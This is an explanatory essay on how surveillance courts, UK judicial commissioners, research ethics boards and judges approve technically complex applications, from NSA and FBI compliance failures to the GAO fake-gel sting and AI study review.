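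The government reported the problem to the court that day. Its explanation was that some NSA staff had apparently believed the limit covered only "archived" data, meaning records already stored in certain databases, so the computer could examine records on arrival. In his order of 2 March for the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2009), Walton wrote that this reading "strains credulity", because the NSA decided when and where to archive the records and could have avoided the limit whenever it liked. The agency also said that its lawyers had approved the process because it resembled what the NSA did with other intelligence. Walton thought that, if this was true, the real cause was that the NSA had treated the records like any other data, although the court had allowed it to have them only on special terms.

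### An applicant that did not understand its own system

The court required the government to report how it was applying the rules each time it asked for a renewal. The first report, in August 2006, said the alert list held 3,980 numbers. According to the report, every foreign number on the list had met the standard, and every American number was either one the court had approved or one in direct contact with such a number. This was false, and the NSA repeated it in similar form in every later report until December 2008.

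A managing lawyer at the NSA had drafted the description and sent it to colleagues, asking them to make sure everything in it was "absolutely true". People who knew how the alert list worked did not correct the draft. The NSA later said the technical staff and the lawyers had used the same terms to mean different things without noticing. It added that "there was no single person who had a complete technical understanding" of the system.

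At a hearing in August 2006, a judge asked the NSA's witness to affirm that the agency's first report was accurate to the best of the witness's knowledge. An oath like this discourages lying, but it does little to prevent errors when the witness's knowledge is incomplete.

Other incidents in Walton's order suggest that much of the NSA's confusion was real and not a cover for deliberate evasion, though Walton did not excuse it. Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts searched the phone records with 2,373 foreign numbers that nobody had checked against the standard. The analysts did not know they were searching those records. The NSA retrained them and changed its software so that they had to deliberately switch on access to the records. One analyst failed to install the new version. Two others, who apparently had it, used 280 unchecked numbers between December 2008 and January 2009.

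The NSA's director had meanwhile ordered engineers to review the whole system. On 18 February 2009, the day after the government sent the court its explanation of the alert list, NSA staff determined that a second automated tool had been routinely searching the records with unapproved numbers since May 2006.

The applicant therefore could not have answered the court's questions correctly even if it had wanted to. Walton wrote that no one inside or outside the NSA could state with adequate certainty whether the agency was following the rules. A demand for more information works only if the applicant has it or can find it. In the case of the FBI's hacking software, Stephen Smith could reasonably assume that someone at the FBI knew how it would be installed, and he could refuse the warrant until the FBI told him.

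### What the court did about it

On 20 February 2009 the NSA installed a technical block meant to stop searches with unapproved numbers. The government argued that the court did not need to do anything more. Walton disagreed, because the engineering review was unfinished and the earlier software change had not worked. He also cited a different surveillance case, in which a filter meant to prevent the NSA from collecting too much had not worked at one site since the site was activated. From then on, he wanted sworn evidence that the agency had tested a remedy and found that it worked.

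He let the collection continue, since the government had repeatedly told the court that it was vital to national security. But he barred analysts from using the data unless the court approved each search. The government could search without approval only to counter an imminent threat to someone's life, and then had to notify the court by 5 p.m. on the next business day. Technical staff could still use the records to test and repair the system.

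Walton's decision to approve individual searches was clever because he had the skill and information to judge them, even though he could not inspect the system. He had to read the facts that linked one phone number to a terrorist group, which judges know how to do. Judging the whole programme would have required him to understand how its databases and automated tools fitted together. The technical block still had to work, because a judge could not review a search that a computer ran without anyone's knowledge.

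Walton was less able to assess whether the programme's value justified the loss of privacy. The government told him that the NSA had sent the FBI 275 reports, and cited three preliminary investigations that resulted. He replied that merely opening an investigation did not seem very significant, and ordered a fuller account. The Department of Justice's *Report of the United States* (2009) supplied one in August, with sworn statements from the directors of the NSA and the FBI. It stated that the records had helped the FBI open 27 full investigations by the end of 2008. This evidence also came entirely from agencies that wanted the programme to continue.

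The same report gave the results of the engineering review, which found no single cause for the violations. The NSA blamed its focus on how analysts used the data, the complexity of the system, and the fact that the people responsible had no shared understanding of it. The review also uncovered more violations, including that NSA staff had approved a significant number of American phone numbers without the required check by the agency's lawyers, and that CIA and FBI analysts could use an NSA database to see search results that still identified Americans. In September 2009 the court let the NSA resume approving its own searches.

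The engineering review achieved what more than two years of reports to the court had not. It had the advantage that the reviewers could examine the system itself and did not start from the NSA's existing description of it.

### Bundled messages in 2011

A similar problem soon emerged in the Section 702 programme. The NSA gets most of its data under that section from companies such as email providers, which hand over a target's messages. It also collects data "upstream", from the cables that carry internet traffic. The court had approved upstream collection on the understanding that the NSA would obtain individual messages to, from or about a target. In May 2011 the government told the court that the equipment captured whole internet "transactions", which could each contain many messages. When someone opens an inbox, for example, information about a screenful of emails may travel together.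 If one of those emails involved a target, the NSA got them all, including emails between Americans who had nothing to do with the target.

John Bates, then the presiding judge, spent months questioning the government about how often this happened. Because the NSA could not answer from its knowledge of the equipment, its staff manually reviewed a random sample of 50,440 transactions from the roughly 13.25 million it had collected upstream in six months. Bates estimated from the results that the NSA was acquiring tens of thousands of purely domestic communications a year. The sample covered only about 0.4% of the transactions, but it gave the court a measurement of what the equipment collected. For an approver without engineering skills, that was probably more useful than another description of how the equipment worked.

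In an opinion dated 3 October 2011, Bates noted that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about the scope of a major collection programme. He accepted the rules for choosing targets but held that the minimisation rules, as the NSA applied them to bundled messages, violated FISA and the Fourth Amendment. When the court finds a defect of this kind, the government must by law either correct it within 30 days or stop that part of the programme.

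The court's refusal to approve part of a major programme led to a real change. The government submitted new rules by the deadline, and Bates approved them in November. The NSA would set aside the bundles most likely to contain domestic messages, let only specially trained analysts see them, and delete upstream data after two years instead of five.

The new rules also barred analysts from searching upstream data for Americans' communications, but the NSA did not comply. In October 2016 the government told the court that analysts had been running such searches much more often than it had previously disclosed. Rosemary Collyer, then the presiding judge, criticised the delay as showing an institutional "lack of candor". In 2017 the NSA stopped collecting messages that merely mentioned a target, which had made the problem worse. The court had again set a sensible condition but had to wait for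 the government to tell it that the NSA had broken it.

### Friends of the court

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed the phone records programme. Two years later, Congress ended bulk collection of the records in the USA FREEDOM Act. The act also tried to make the court's procedure less one-sided by requiring the court to keep a list of at least five people who could serve as friends of the court. They may be experts in privacy, intelligence collection, communications technology or another useful field, and they must be eligible for a security clearance.

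Under the act, the court must appoint one of them when a case raises a novel or significant question of law, unless it finds that an appointment would not be appropriate. It may also appoint one in any other case, including for technical help. The presumption that the court needs help therefore applies to difficult legal questions but not to difficult technical ones. The alert list probably would not have raised a novel or significant question of law. The NSA described it as applying a familiar standard to a list of phone numbers, and only someone who doubted that description would have thought to call an expert.

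Finding experts is also difficult, as Collyer described in 2017. Candidates must know how large communications systems work, be able to get a clearance, and be willing to work on secret cases at short notice. A person who meets these requirements may well have learned about such systems at one of the agencies that apply to the court.

Even a good expert serving as a friend of the court depends mainly on the government's filings, just as the judge does, because there is hardly any public research on an NSA database. The federal defenders in the Chicago simulator case had more to work with, since they could cite public research on phone towers.

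In April 2024 Congress extended the system to the annual review of Section 702. The court must now appoint a friend of the court to help with each certification unless it finds that this would be inappropriate or cause undue delay. It must rule on the certification within 60 days of the appointment or of the government's submission, whichever comes first.

The first results are modestly encouraging. In December 2024 the court appointed two lawyers, Amy Jeffress and Winston Kirby Mayo, to help it review a new certification for intelligence on drug trafficking. Two months later it found parts of the government's querying and minimisation rules unlawful, although it had approved similar rules for other certifications. The appointments may have contributed, but the new certification also differed from the others because its targets needed no link to a foreign government or terrorist group, and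 the collection was more likely to capture Americans' messages and evidence of ordinary drug crimes.

In January 2025 the court appointed the same two lawyers to help with the three main certifications. The lawyers acknowledged that the rules met the Fourth Amendment under the court's earlier decisions, and the court approved them in March. Both times, the lawyers worked on legal questions. In the second case the court asked them what counted as intelligence about international drug trafficking, and whether the rules were adequate if the government's broad answer was right. The court's list of questions did not include how the FBI's search software worked, which turned out to be a serious problem.

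### A filter that was also a search

The FBI can search Section 702 data for an American's messages without a warrant, but it must have reason to expect that the search will find foreign intelligence or, in a few cases, evidence of a crime. The 2024 law also required FBI staff to get approval from a supervisor or lawyer for such searches and to record their reasons, and it required the Justice Department to audit every search. These rules apply to a "query", so whether they cover a particular search depends on how that word is defined.

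An FBI system had an "advanced filter function". Users chose a case file or a targeted account from a menu and saw a list of the people who had been in contact with the target. They could then select one of those people and read that person's communications. To the user, this looked like filtering results that were already on the screen. If the software did only that, it ran no new query. But if it searched the raw data for the selected person's account, it ran a query, and the stricter rules applied whenever that person was American.

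Justice Department overseers learned of the tool in August 2024, according to *FISA Section 702* (2026), a briefing by the Brennan Center for Justice, which campaigns for a warrant requirement. The following month, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court ordered the government to report on whether the tool ran queries. The department concluded in February 2025 that it did, according to the court's March opinion. The department had no access to historical data that would show whether those queries had followed the rules, and was still working out with the FBI what records might exist. The FBI switched the tool off and promised that, before turning it back on, it would tell the court how the tool would comply.

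The same opinion contains encouraging figures on the FBI's other searches. The department audited 19,364 queries in 17 field divisions and found that 171, or 0.9%, did not meet the legal standard. In the audits that the 2024 law required, 31 of 4,732 queries failed, or 0.66%. But an audit can examine only recorded searches, and the filter's queries were missing from the count, so these error rates cover only some of the FBI's searches.

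The FBI's published totals have the same flaw. They fell from 119,383 searches for Americans' data in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The Brennan Center argues that the true number for 2024 is probably unknowable, which seems right unless the FBI finds usable logs. It also accuses the FBI of systematically violating the new law. That is a fair description of the missing records and approvals, but it doesn't establish how many of the searches were unjustified. The court found "on balance" that the agencies were likely to follow their rules, and approved the certifications for another year.

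Other parts of the opinion describe similar gaps. An FBI alert automatically marked some items as empty when they may have contained intelligence, which could have caused the FBI to keep them for too long. The bureau could not determine how many items were affected because it could not distinguish automatic markings from manual ones. A coding error in a November 2020 software update stopped the deletion of emails and chats without attachments, so the FBI kept about 72 million items that it should have erased under rules the court had approved. Staff opened 130,514 of them after their deletion date.

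The court did question some of what it was told. The NSA had a system that automatically ran searches using identifiers collected under a different legal authority, and the government assured the court that these searches were lawful in practice. The judge wrote that the government's information did not fully support that conclusion and ordered it to provide more, but the system could keep running in the meantime.

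### The secret ruling of March 2026

The problem came back a year later. On 17 March 2026 the court renewed the certifications but objected to filtering tools that the FBI, the NSA and other agencies were using, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse*. The opinion is still classified, and most of what the public knows comes from anonymous officials and a page of government talking points. According to the talking points, the court found that the approach to certain technical capabilities "could present deficiencies". The government had until 16 April to correct the problem or appeal.

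According to The New York Times, the court held that when an analyst narrows the results of a search about a foreign target to an American's messages, that counts as a query about the American, and that the agencies must redesign their tools accordingly. If this is accurate, the judge has moved from asking what one FBI tool does to setting a general rule for how such tools must work. The Brennan Center, relying on press reports, says the FBI had been using a second filter similar to the one it switched off, apparently with the Justice Department's approval.

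*DOJ to appeal intelligence court ruling over use of spying power* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that the department decided to appeal. In a speech in the Congressional Record (2026), Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, called the court's findings "major compliance problems" and complained that earlier administrations would have worked with the court to fix them. But an appeal is a legitimate way to settle what counts as a query. The outcome does not appear to be public.

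Congress has had trouble getting the opinion released. The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for a public version by 15 May, so that senators could use it in the debate over renewing Section 702. The administration missed that date, according to a statement from Senator Wyden's office (*Wyden Statement on Trump Administration Ignoring Request from Senate Intelligence Committee Leadership*). It then missed the legal deadline of 13 September (Baratta, 2026, *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*). On 24 November the privacy organisation EPIC sued for the document.

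By then Congress had failed to renew Section 702, and it was automatically repealed on 12 June 2026, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains. Collection continues because the law lets a certification run until it expires, which the Brennan Center calculates will be on 17 March 2027. The programme now depends on a single approval, which the public cannot read and in which the judge reportedly found fault with the tools.

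Leading members of both parties want to restore the law before the new Congress meets in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) described one plan, to attach it to the annual defence bill, but that was still undecided on 18 November. The law had not been restored by 4 December.

Civil liberties groups want any new law to require a warrant or other court order before officials search for an American's messages. A judge would have to approve each search, as Walton required in 2009, and the court would not have to predict how a whole programme will behave. But the requirement would apply only to what legally counts as a search. If a tool runs queries that its users and overseers think are filtering, nobody will think to ask for a warrant.

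### Britain's Technology Advisory Panel

British judges who approve surveillance have a permanent source of technical advice. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister signs the warrant for the most intrusive kinds of surveillance, and a judicial commissioner must approve it before it takes effect. In urgent cases the warrant can take effect first, and the commissioner reviews it within three working days. The commissioners are serving or retired senior judges, led by the Investigatory Powers Commissioner. A commissioner who refuses a warrant must give written reasons, and the minister can then ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner to decide.

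Section 246 of the act requires the Investigatory Powers Commissioner to maintain a Technology Advisory Panel. The panel advises on how changing technology affects the use of surveillance powers, and on techniques for using those powers with less intrusion into privacy. The commissioner and ministers can request advice, and the panel can also offer it to the commissioner unasked. Its first chair was Bernard Silverman, a statistician and former chief scientific adviser to the Home Office. One of its early projects was a 2018 conference on how to measure intrusions into privacy, a question judges face whenever they decide whether a warrant is proportionate.

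The panel has two advantages over the American friends of the court. It exists before any case arises, so a judge does not have to recognise a technical problem to have an expert. Its members can also build up knowledge over several years, whereas a friend of the court may have 60 days. However, the panel's main job is to keep the commissioners informed about technology in general, and it does not vet every warrant. A commissioner who reads an individual application still has to notice that something in it needs explaining.

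According to the commissioner's annual reports, judges refuse a very small share of warrants. An approval rate can't show how well the judges review warrants or whether the panel helps them.

A British case from 2019 shows the limits of expert advice. MI5, the domestic security service, disclosed that it had lost control of some of the data it had obtained under warrants. It did not know exactly what data one of its computer environments held, who had copied the data or whether anyone had deleted it on time. Adrian Fulford, then the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, concluded that MI5 had handled the data unlawfully. The commissioners had relied on MI5's assurances about its safeguards when they approved warrants. Fulford could not reconcile those assurances with what MI5 had known for a long time. He had inspectors, which the American court did not, and he sent them into MI5. He also required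 new assurances before the commissioners would approve further warrants.

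## Research ethics boards reviewing science outside their members' fields

Research ethics boards, called institutional review boards (IRBs) in the United States, approve studies on people before they begin. US rules require each IRB to have the expertise its work needs, whereas judges who approve surveillance are not expected to be engineers. Congress made IRBs compulsory for federally funded research in 1974, after the public learned that government doctors in Tuskegee, Alabama, had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated to study them. IRBs must also approve any trial of an experimental drug or medical device, whoever funds it.

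### Who sits on a board and what it can decide

A board has at least five members with different backgrounds. They must include a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other connection to the institution. Together, they must have the professional competence to review the research the board receives. They vote on whether a study keeps the risks to participants low, whether the likely benefits justify those risks, and whether people will know enough to consent.

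The board can approve a study, require changes, disapprove it, or defer it if the board can't yet judge it. In *Research Ethics Boards/IRBs May Have Gaps in Expertise* (Kusterbeck, 2026), Bruce Gordon, who chairs the boards at the University of Nebraska Medical Center, says they often defer a study because the researchers have not given enough background to justify the risks. A board that disapproves a study must give its reasons in writing and let the researchers respond. University officials may stop a study the board has approved, but they can't allow one it has disapproved.

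No board can include every kind of specialist. Gordon jokes that it would need 147 members. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) therefore lets a board, "in its discretion", invite people with special competence to help it, but those people may not vote. Their role resembles that of the technical advisers some judges appoint.

Because the rule is discretionary, a board, like the US surveillance court, has to notice that it needs help. When Gordon inspects other boards for accreditation, he asks how they would review a trial in paediatric neuro-ophthalmology with no such specialist among their members. He hopes to hear that they would call in a consultant. A board that reviews ten studies a year may not know whom to call, and a town may have only one suitable expert.

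### The gel that did not exist

In 2008 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested the system with fake applications. Kutz (2009), in *Human Subjects Research*, reported the results to a House subcommittee. His investigators had invented a company and a gel called Adhesiabloc, to be poured into a woman's abdomen after surgery to help her heal. According to the hearing record, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (2009), the dose was one litre, and the application named an ingredient that made up 2.5% of the gel but did not say what the other 97.5% was. GAO had modelled the study on a real one, for a product that the FDA withdrew after patients died or developed infections.

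GAO sent the application to three independent boards, which are companies that review other organisations' research for a fee. It chose boards that seemed to require little paperwork, and picked one partly because it offered a discount coupon.

That board, Coast IRB of Colorado Springs, approved the study by seven votes to none. It required only minor changes, chiefly a consent form readable at a fifth-grade level. In its minutes, the board called the gel "probably very safe". It skipped a risk assessment because the fake company had claimed that the FDA had already cleared the device. A search of the FDA's public database would have shown no such clearance. The doctor who led the review wondered whether the claim was true, but he told his colleagues that it would not affect his recommendation. The chair relied on him and voted without reading the full study protocol.

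The other two boards asked questions that the investigators could not answer. The first asked for the results of animal tests mentioned in the protocol, and its manager worried that the gel could cause infection or sepsis. The second asked for the diagram on which the surgeon would record his incisions. Its members voted unanimously to reject the study, and one member with 15 years' experience said there was no evidence that the gel was safe to put into a human body. GAO then withdrew both applications.

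Coast had a specialist. Its chief executive, Daniel Dueber, testified that the reviewing doctor performed this kind of surgery himself and used a similar product. The boards that refused did so largely because they asked for evidence that the application mentioned but did not include, and noticing a missing attachment takes little surgical knowledge. Having a specialist may have made Coast's review worse, because the chair left the reading to him.

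None of the three boards, including those that refused the study, questioned the researcher's fake CV or forged medical licence. Coast argued in its defence that GAO had forged the licence in response to the company's request for proof, BioWorld reported. That is a fair point about the licence, but it does not address the FDA clearance. When the House committee asked for its records five months after the approval, Coast established within a few hours that the study was a sham.

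We can learn very little about boards in general from two refusals out of three. Even if GAO had picked the boards at random, the result would be compatible with a catch rate anywhere between about 9% and 99%. Representative Edward Markey said that Coast had approved all 356 studies in the records it gave the committee, with one dissenting vote among 2,492. Dueber disputed the count, and a high approval rate proves little by itself.

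### Approvals that rested on other approvals

GAO also created a fake board, with a dog named Trooper as its president, and registered it with the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The names on GAO's paperwork included April Phuls and Timothy Wittless. A real company asked this board to approve a new site for a trial involving invasive surgery, and the company's research coordinator later cited the board's low price and quick turnaround. HHS then accepted an assurance, a formal promise to follow the rules on human research, from the fake device company. The assurance named the fake board as the reviewer.

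HHS had three employees for about 600 such filings a month and did not check whether the information in them was true. Officials said that more checking would not be worthwhile even with more staff, because anyone who lied would probably be caught when applying for federal money. But staff at one of the boards that refused the gel said that the assurance number had made the company look credible, because it meant that HHS had recognised the company.

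Joanne Less, an FDA official, told the hearing that a trial of such a risky device also needs the FDA's approval. But if a board decides that a device is riskier than the company said, the company itself must report this to the FDA within five days, and Less admitted that the agency would not necessarily know if it failed to. A dishonest company that got past a careless board could therefore avoid FDA review as well.

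An applicant with a bad study could submit it to one board after another until one approves it. Suppose that each board has a two-thirds chance of refusing the study and that the boards decide independently. An applicant who tries three boards then has a 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%, chance of at least one approval. In 2002 the FDA considered a rule that would have made researchers disclose earlier refusals, but the government dropped it in 2006 because it judged that applicants did not shop among boards often enough to matter.

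On 14 April 2009 the FDA sent Coast a warning letter. According to the FDA's *Questions and Answers on Coast IRB April 14, 2009 Warning Letter* (2009), the company agreed to review no new FDA-regulated studies and to allow no new participants into existing ones. Coast was overseeing about 300 active studies by about 3,000 researchers. The FDA had no specific knowledge that any of these studies was unsafe, and people already enrolled could continue. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Coast IRB closes doors after GAO sting* (2009) reported that within two weeks Coast announced it would close and transfer its trials to other boards.

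### Gaps in expertise

*A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025) searched for every English-language study of how boards find and train members with the right expertise, and found 38. Most were surveys and interviews, and 16 covered only the United States. Few suggested that boards lack scientific expertise in general. The problems arose in unfamiliar or fast-moving fields, including neuroscience and data science. Boards that brought in outside experts found them helpful, but hardly anyone has recorded how often boards do so.

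The review also reports that scientists and doctors tend to dominate meetings. Members without scientific training concentrate on the consent form and rely on the scientists for the rest, much as Coast's board did. Adding a specialist therefore gives a board more knowledge but may mean that fewer members examine the study closely.

*Challenges of Conducting Risk‐Benefit Analysis of Early Phase Clinical Trials* (2025), a survey of US board chairs, found that of 130 boards that review trials for neurological diseases, 27 (21%) had no member with expertise in those diseases. Some of these 27 boards may have used consultants.

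Boards also learn from applicants. *Researchers' Experiences with IRB Oversight of Psychedelic Research* (2026) describes researchers who overcame misunderstandings about psychedelic drugs by educating their boards, and who were generally positive about the result. But the study includes only the researchers' accounts, and they would naturally count it as a success when a board came to agree with them. A board that learns about a drug from the person who wants to test it is in much the same position as a magistrate who learns about a phone tracker from the police who want to use it.

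### The same study before different boards

England offers better evidence on consistency because one authority coordinates 67 research ethics committees and sometimes sends the same application to many of them. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) compared the minutes from two such exercises and added a third case, in which researchers submitted one trial to 12 committees that did not know about the comparison.

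They scored each committee by the share of its themes that at least half of the committees also raised. A committee that raised only such themes would score 1.

| Study under review | Committees | Final refusals | Common themes | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese herbal medicine for urinary infections | 15 | 6 | 8 | 0.23 |
| Sleep boxes for newborn babies | 20 | 5 | 14 | 0.35 |
| Feeding premature babies around blood transfusions | 12 | 3 | 7 | 0.32 |

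The committees raised 130 different themes about the herbal medicine study, so most concerns came from a minority of the committees. The minutes did not make clear why six committees refused it while nine asked for changes.

This is weaker evidence against the committees than it looks. The score penalises a committee that spots a serious flaw everyone else has missed. In the first two exercises, committees could not question the researchers, so they may have refused studies they would have approved after a short conversation. In the third case they could, and nine of the 12 eventually approved the trial. All three refusals concerned its plan to enrol babies unless the parents opted out, and two of those committees thought this wrong for any randomised trial. This was an ethical disagreement that expertise in neonatal medicine would not have settled.

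Boards can also agree almost completely on a simple study. In *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, 14 US hospitals submitted the same improvement study, and all 14 received approval with no changes to the protocol or consent form.

### AI research as the current test

Boards reviewing AI studies often lack both the expertise and the information they need. Brian Jackson, a pathologist at the University of Utah, says in Relias Media's *IRBs Are Reviewing Artificial Intelligence Research, Outside Expertise Needed* that researchers and board members may not know the right questions to ask about a commercial tool, and that its developer may not be forthcoming about bias or privacy risks. Donella Comeau, vice chair of the board at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, told a conference in December 2023 that boards often do not get complete disclosures, partly because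 companies want to protect trade secrets. The Report on Research Compliance (2024), which covered her talk, also quotes her as saying that boards mostly treat AI studies like any other research and may class them as minimal risk or exempt.

The most detailed attempt to help reviewers is the *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025), written by the MRCT Center, a clinical trials research group linked to Harvard, and WCG, a company that runs independent boards. Reviewers work through seven questions, first establishing whether the project is research, whether it involves human participants, and whether the AI is the treatment under study or only helps with administration, such as transcribing interviews. They then ask where the algorithm came from and whether anyone has analysed its risks. If the protocol doesn't describe the algorithm in enough detail, they request more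 information. The last two questions are whether the study is exempt and whether its risks require review by the full board.

The framework then divides AI studies into phases, so that a board does not ask everything at once:

- In discovery, when researchers are first developing an algorithm, the board concentrates on where the data came from and whether people consented to its use.
- In translation, when researchers test how well the algorithm performs, the board looks at its intended use and at how they will measure errors.
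- In deployment, when the output could affect a participant's care, the board checks who reviews that output before anyone acts on it.

Some algorithms keep learning during a study, so participants may encounter a different system from the one the board approved. The framework proposes agreeing in advance on which changes in performance would send the study back to the board. Approval then depends on a condition that researchers can measure.

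The questions should help a board notice missing information, which was the main strength of the two boards that refused the gel. They help less with judging the answers. A member may learn to ask for an algorithm's false negative rate without knowing whether 8% is good. The framework tells boards to seek advice on unfamiliar issues, but states that complete information about a proprietary system may not be available.

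Institutions have also made their own changes. At Cornell University, the chief information security officer and a legal office liaison regularly attend board meetings. Unlike the consultant rule, this arrangement doesn't require anyone to recognise a security problem before an expert hears about it. Emory University has an AI expert, the imaging scientist Chuan Huang, among its reviewers. Huang notes in slides for applicants, *IRB Review of AI in Medical Research* (2026), that institutions are still working out how to review AI studies. Comeau wants standard protocol templates, which would make applicants answer the AI questions before the board meets.

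No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to show that any of these measures leads to better decisions. Cornell's board administrator called the experts' attendance "really critical", but that is the opinion of someone who arranged it. Evidence is also lacking outside AI research. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) found that the two responsible federal agencies had never assessed how well boards protect people, partly because nobody has a validated way to measure it. GAO suggested several approaches, including mock protocols like the one it used in 2008. The agencies met with experts, and GAO closed the recommendation as implemented, although HHS had adopted no new way to measure effectiveness.

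AI can also cause harm outside a board's remit. Hospitals used an algorithm to identify patients with complex needs, and it underestimated the needs of Black patients. No board reviewed it because the hospitals were managing care, not doing research. Even when a board reviews a study, US rules bar it from considering the long-range effects of applying the results. Margaret Levi and colleagues at Stanford have proposed a separate Ethics and Society Review to fill this gap. Researchers write a short statement of how others might misuse their work and what they will do about it, and a faculty panel discusses doubtful cases with them.

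### Advice that did not bind

An ethics committee may recognize a problem and still be unable to prevent it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. They wanted to measure how persuasive AI could be. Some accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The forum banned undisclosed AI comments, and its users had not consented to the experiment.

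A faculty ethics committee had reviewed the plan in April 2024. According to the university, the committee called this part of the project exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules in full. The researchers went ahead without telling the participants and broke the forum's rules. The university said the committee's assessments were recommendations without legal force. The forum's moderators said the researchers had also switched from arguments based on general values to arguments tailored to each user without first going back to the committee.

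The committee had enough skill and information to identify the two issues that later caused the outcry, but it had no power to refuse the study. It is less clear whether it would have used that power. After the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but told the moderators that the risks had been minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. The researchers then decided not to publish. The university said the committee would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand. These changes are sensible, but they do not make the committee's advice binding.

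Technology companies have set up similar bodies. Phoebe Friesen, a bioethicist at McGill University, told Relias Media that many of the industry's new boards are only advisory and work out of public view. She and her co-authors recommend giving board members clear authority over whether research goes ahead.

### Relying on another institution's board

A hospital can delegate ethics review to another institution's board, which then decides for both. *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research* explains that the National Institutes of Health and the revised federal rules now require this for most federally funded studies at several US sites. Participants in the workshop behind that paper wanted more exceptions, because arranging to rely on another board can take more work than a quick local review of a low-risk study.

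A board that lacks the expertise to review a trial can delegate the review to one that has it. The think tank IFP argues that a university's board may see a given type of complex trial once a year, whereas an independent board that reviews hundreds learns where such trials go wrong. IFP wants academic researchers to be able to choose among accredited boards, so that slow boards feel pressure to improve. In India, each site's committee normally reviews a trial separately. *Ethics review of multi-centre trials in India* (2026) reports that only 21% of researchers and 31% of committee members want to keep that system.

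The argument from experience is plausible, but Coast was experienced too. A board that earns fees from applicants has a reason to please them, and Coast advertised its speed. When researchers choose the board, competition can reward quick approval as easily as good review. It would be safer if the institution chose the board and applicants had to disclose earlier refusals.

Delegation also concentrates errors. If 14 hospitals all rely on one careless board to review a study, its mistake endangers patients at every hospital instead of just one. Independent boards reviewed 25% of research on certain experimental drugs in 2012 and 48% in 2021, while mergers reduced the number of these boards. The FDA found in 2024 that independent boards handled about half of the research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it selected for inspection. It now plans to inspect each independent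 board at least once every five years.

### Language models as first readers

Some ethicists want language models to read applications before the board does. Zhao (2025) reports in *Ethicists flirt with AI to review human research* that supporters say the models could flag errors and omissions, leaving people more time for difficult ethical questions. Critics fear that the models will perpetuate biases and that reviewers will rely on them too much.

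The case for screening is strongest for mechanical checks. A program could have looked up Adhesiabloc's clearance number or detected that the animal results were missing, and Coast's seven members did neither. Whether screening raises the catch rate depends on what the reviewers do afterwards. In a hypothetical example, a board catches 80% of faulty applications alone, and a model flags 60% of them. If the board confirms every flagged fault and still reads the rest as carefully as before, it catches 92%. If it reads only what the model flags, it catches 60%, which is less than the 80% it caught without help.

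*Chat-IRB?* proposes a more ambitious model that would use a board's past decisions to give a preliminary review and check new decisions for consistency with old ones. This might reduce arbitrary requests for changes. But the English exercises suggest that past decisions are an unreliable guide to what is right. A model that learned from one of the three committees that rejected opt-out consent would recommend refusal, while one that learned from any of the other nine might not. Each model would make its own committee's decisions more consistent but would not reduce disagreement between committees.

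The existing AI tools are also weak. *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review* (2026) cites a preliminary review of 42 applications built on ChatGPT to help researchers with ethics submissions. Only four had training specific to this purpose, and only five could describe what an IRB does, what it reviews and what consent requires. Current general models would probably answer such basic questions much better, but that wouldn't show that they can find a flaw in a trial.

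Applicants are using AI as well. Thomas Harter, who chairs a board at a Wisconsin health system, says in *Ethical Controversy Over Researchers — and Soon, IRBs — Using AI Tools* (Kusterbeck, 2025) that its members have begun to receive protocols that do not sound right and make them ask who wrote them. AI could make asking for more evidence, which worked against the invented gel, a weaker defence. GAO's investigators gave up on two boards because they lacked the time and technical knowledge to invent the missing documents. A language model can now produce convincing animal results or a surgical plan in minutes, so boards that ask for more evidence will increasingly have to check that it is real.

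## Judges who appoint technical advisers

A judge in an ordinary lawsuit hears from two opposing sides, which magistrates, FISA judges and ethics boards seldom do. Each side can hire experts and question the other side's. But when two well-qualified scientists contradict each other on every point, the judge may learn many facts at the hearing and still not know which scientist is right.

### The judge as gatekeeper

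Since 1993, US federal judges have had to decide whether scientific testimony is reliable before a jury may hear it. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, two families claimed that a drug for morning sickness had caused their children's birth defects. The lower courts excluded the families' experts because other scientists did not generally accept their methods. The Supreme Court held that general acceptance could not be the only test and that judges must examine reliability themselves. The judge therefore acts as the approver, and the party offering the expert is the applicant.

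The Court suggested several things for judges to consider, which the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, summarises:

- whether anyone can test the theory, and whether a test could show it to be false (falsifiability)
- whether other scientists have reviewed the work for publication
- how often the technique gives wrong answers (its error rate)
- whether there are standards for applying the technique
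- whether scientists in the field generally accept it

Judges may weigh these factors flexibly, but they must assess the expert's method, not the conclusion. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting in part, wrote that he did not know what it meant to say that a theory's scientific status depends on its falsifiability, and that he suspected some federal judges would not know either.

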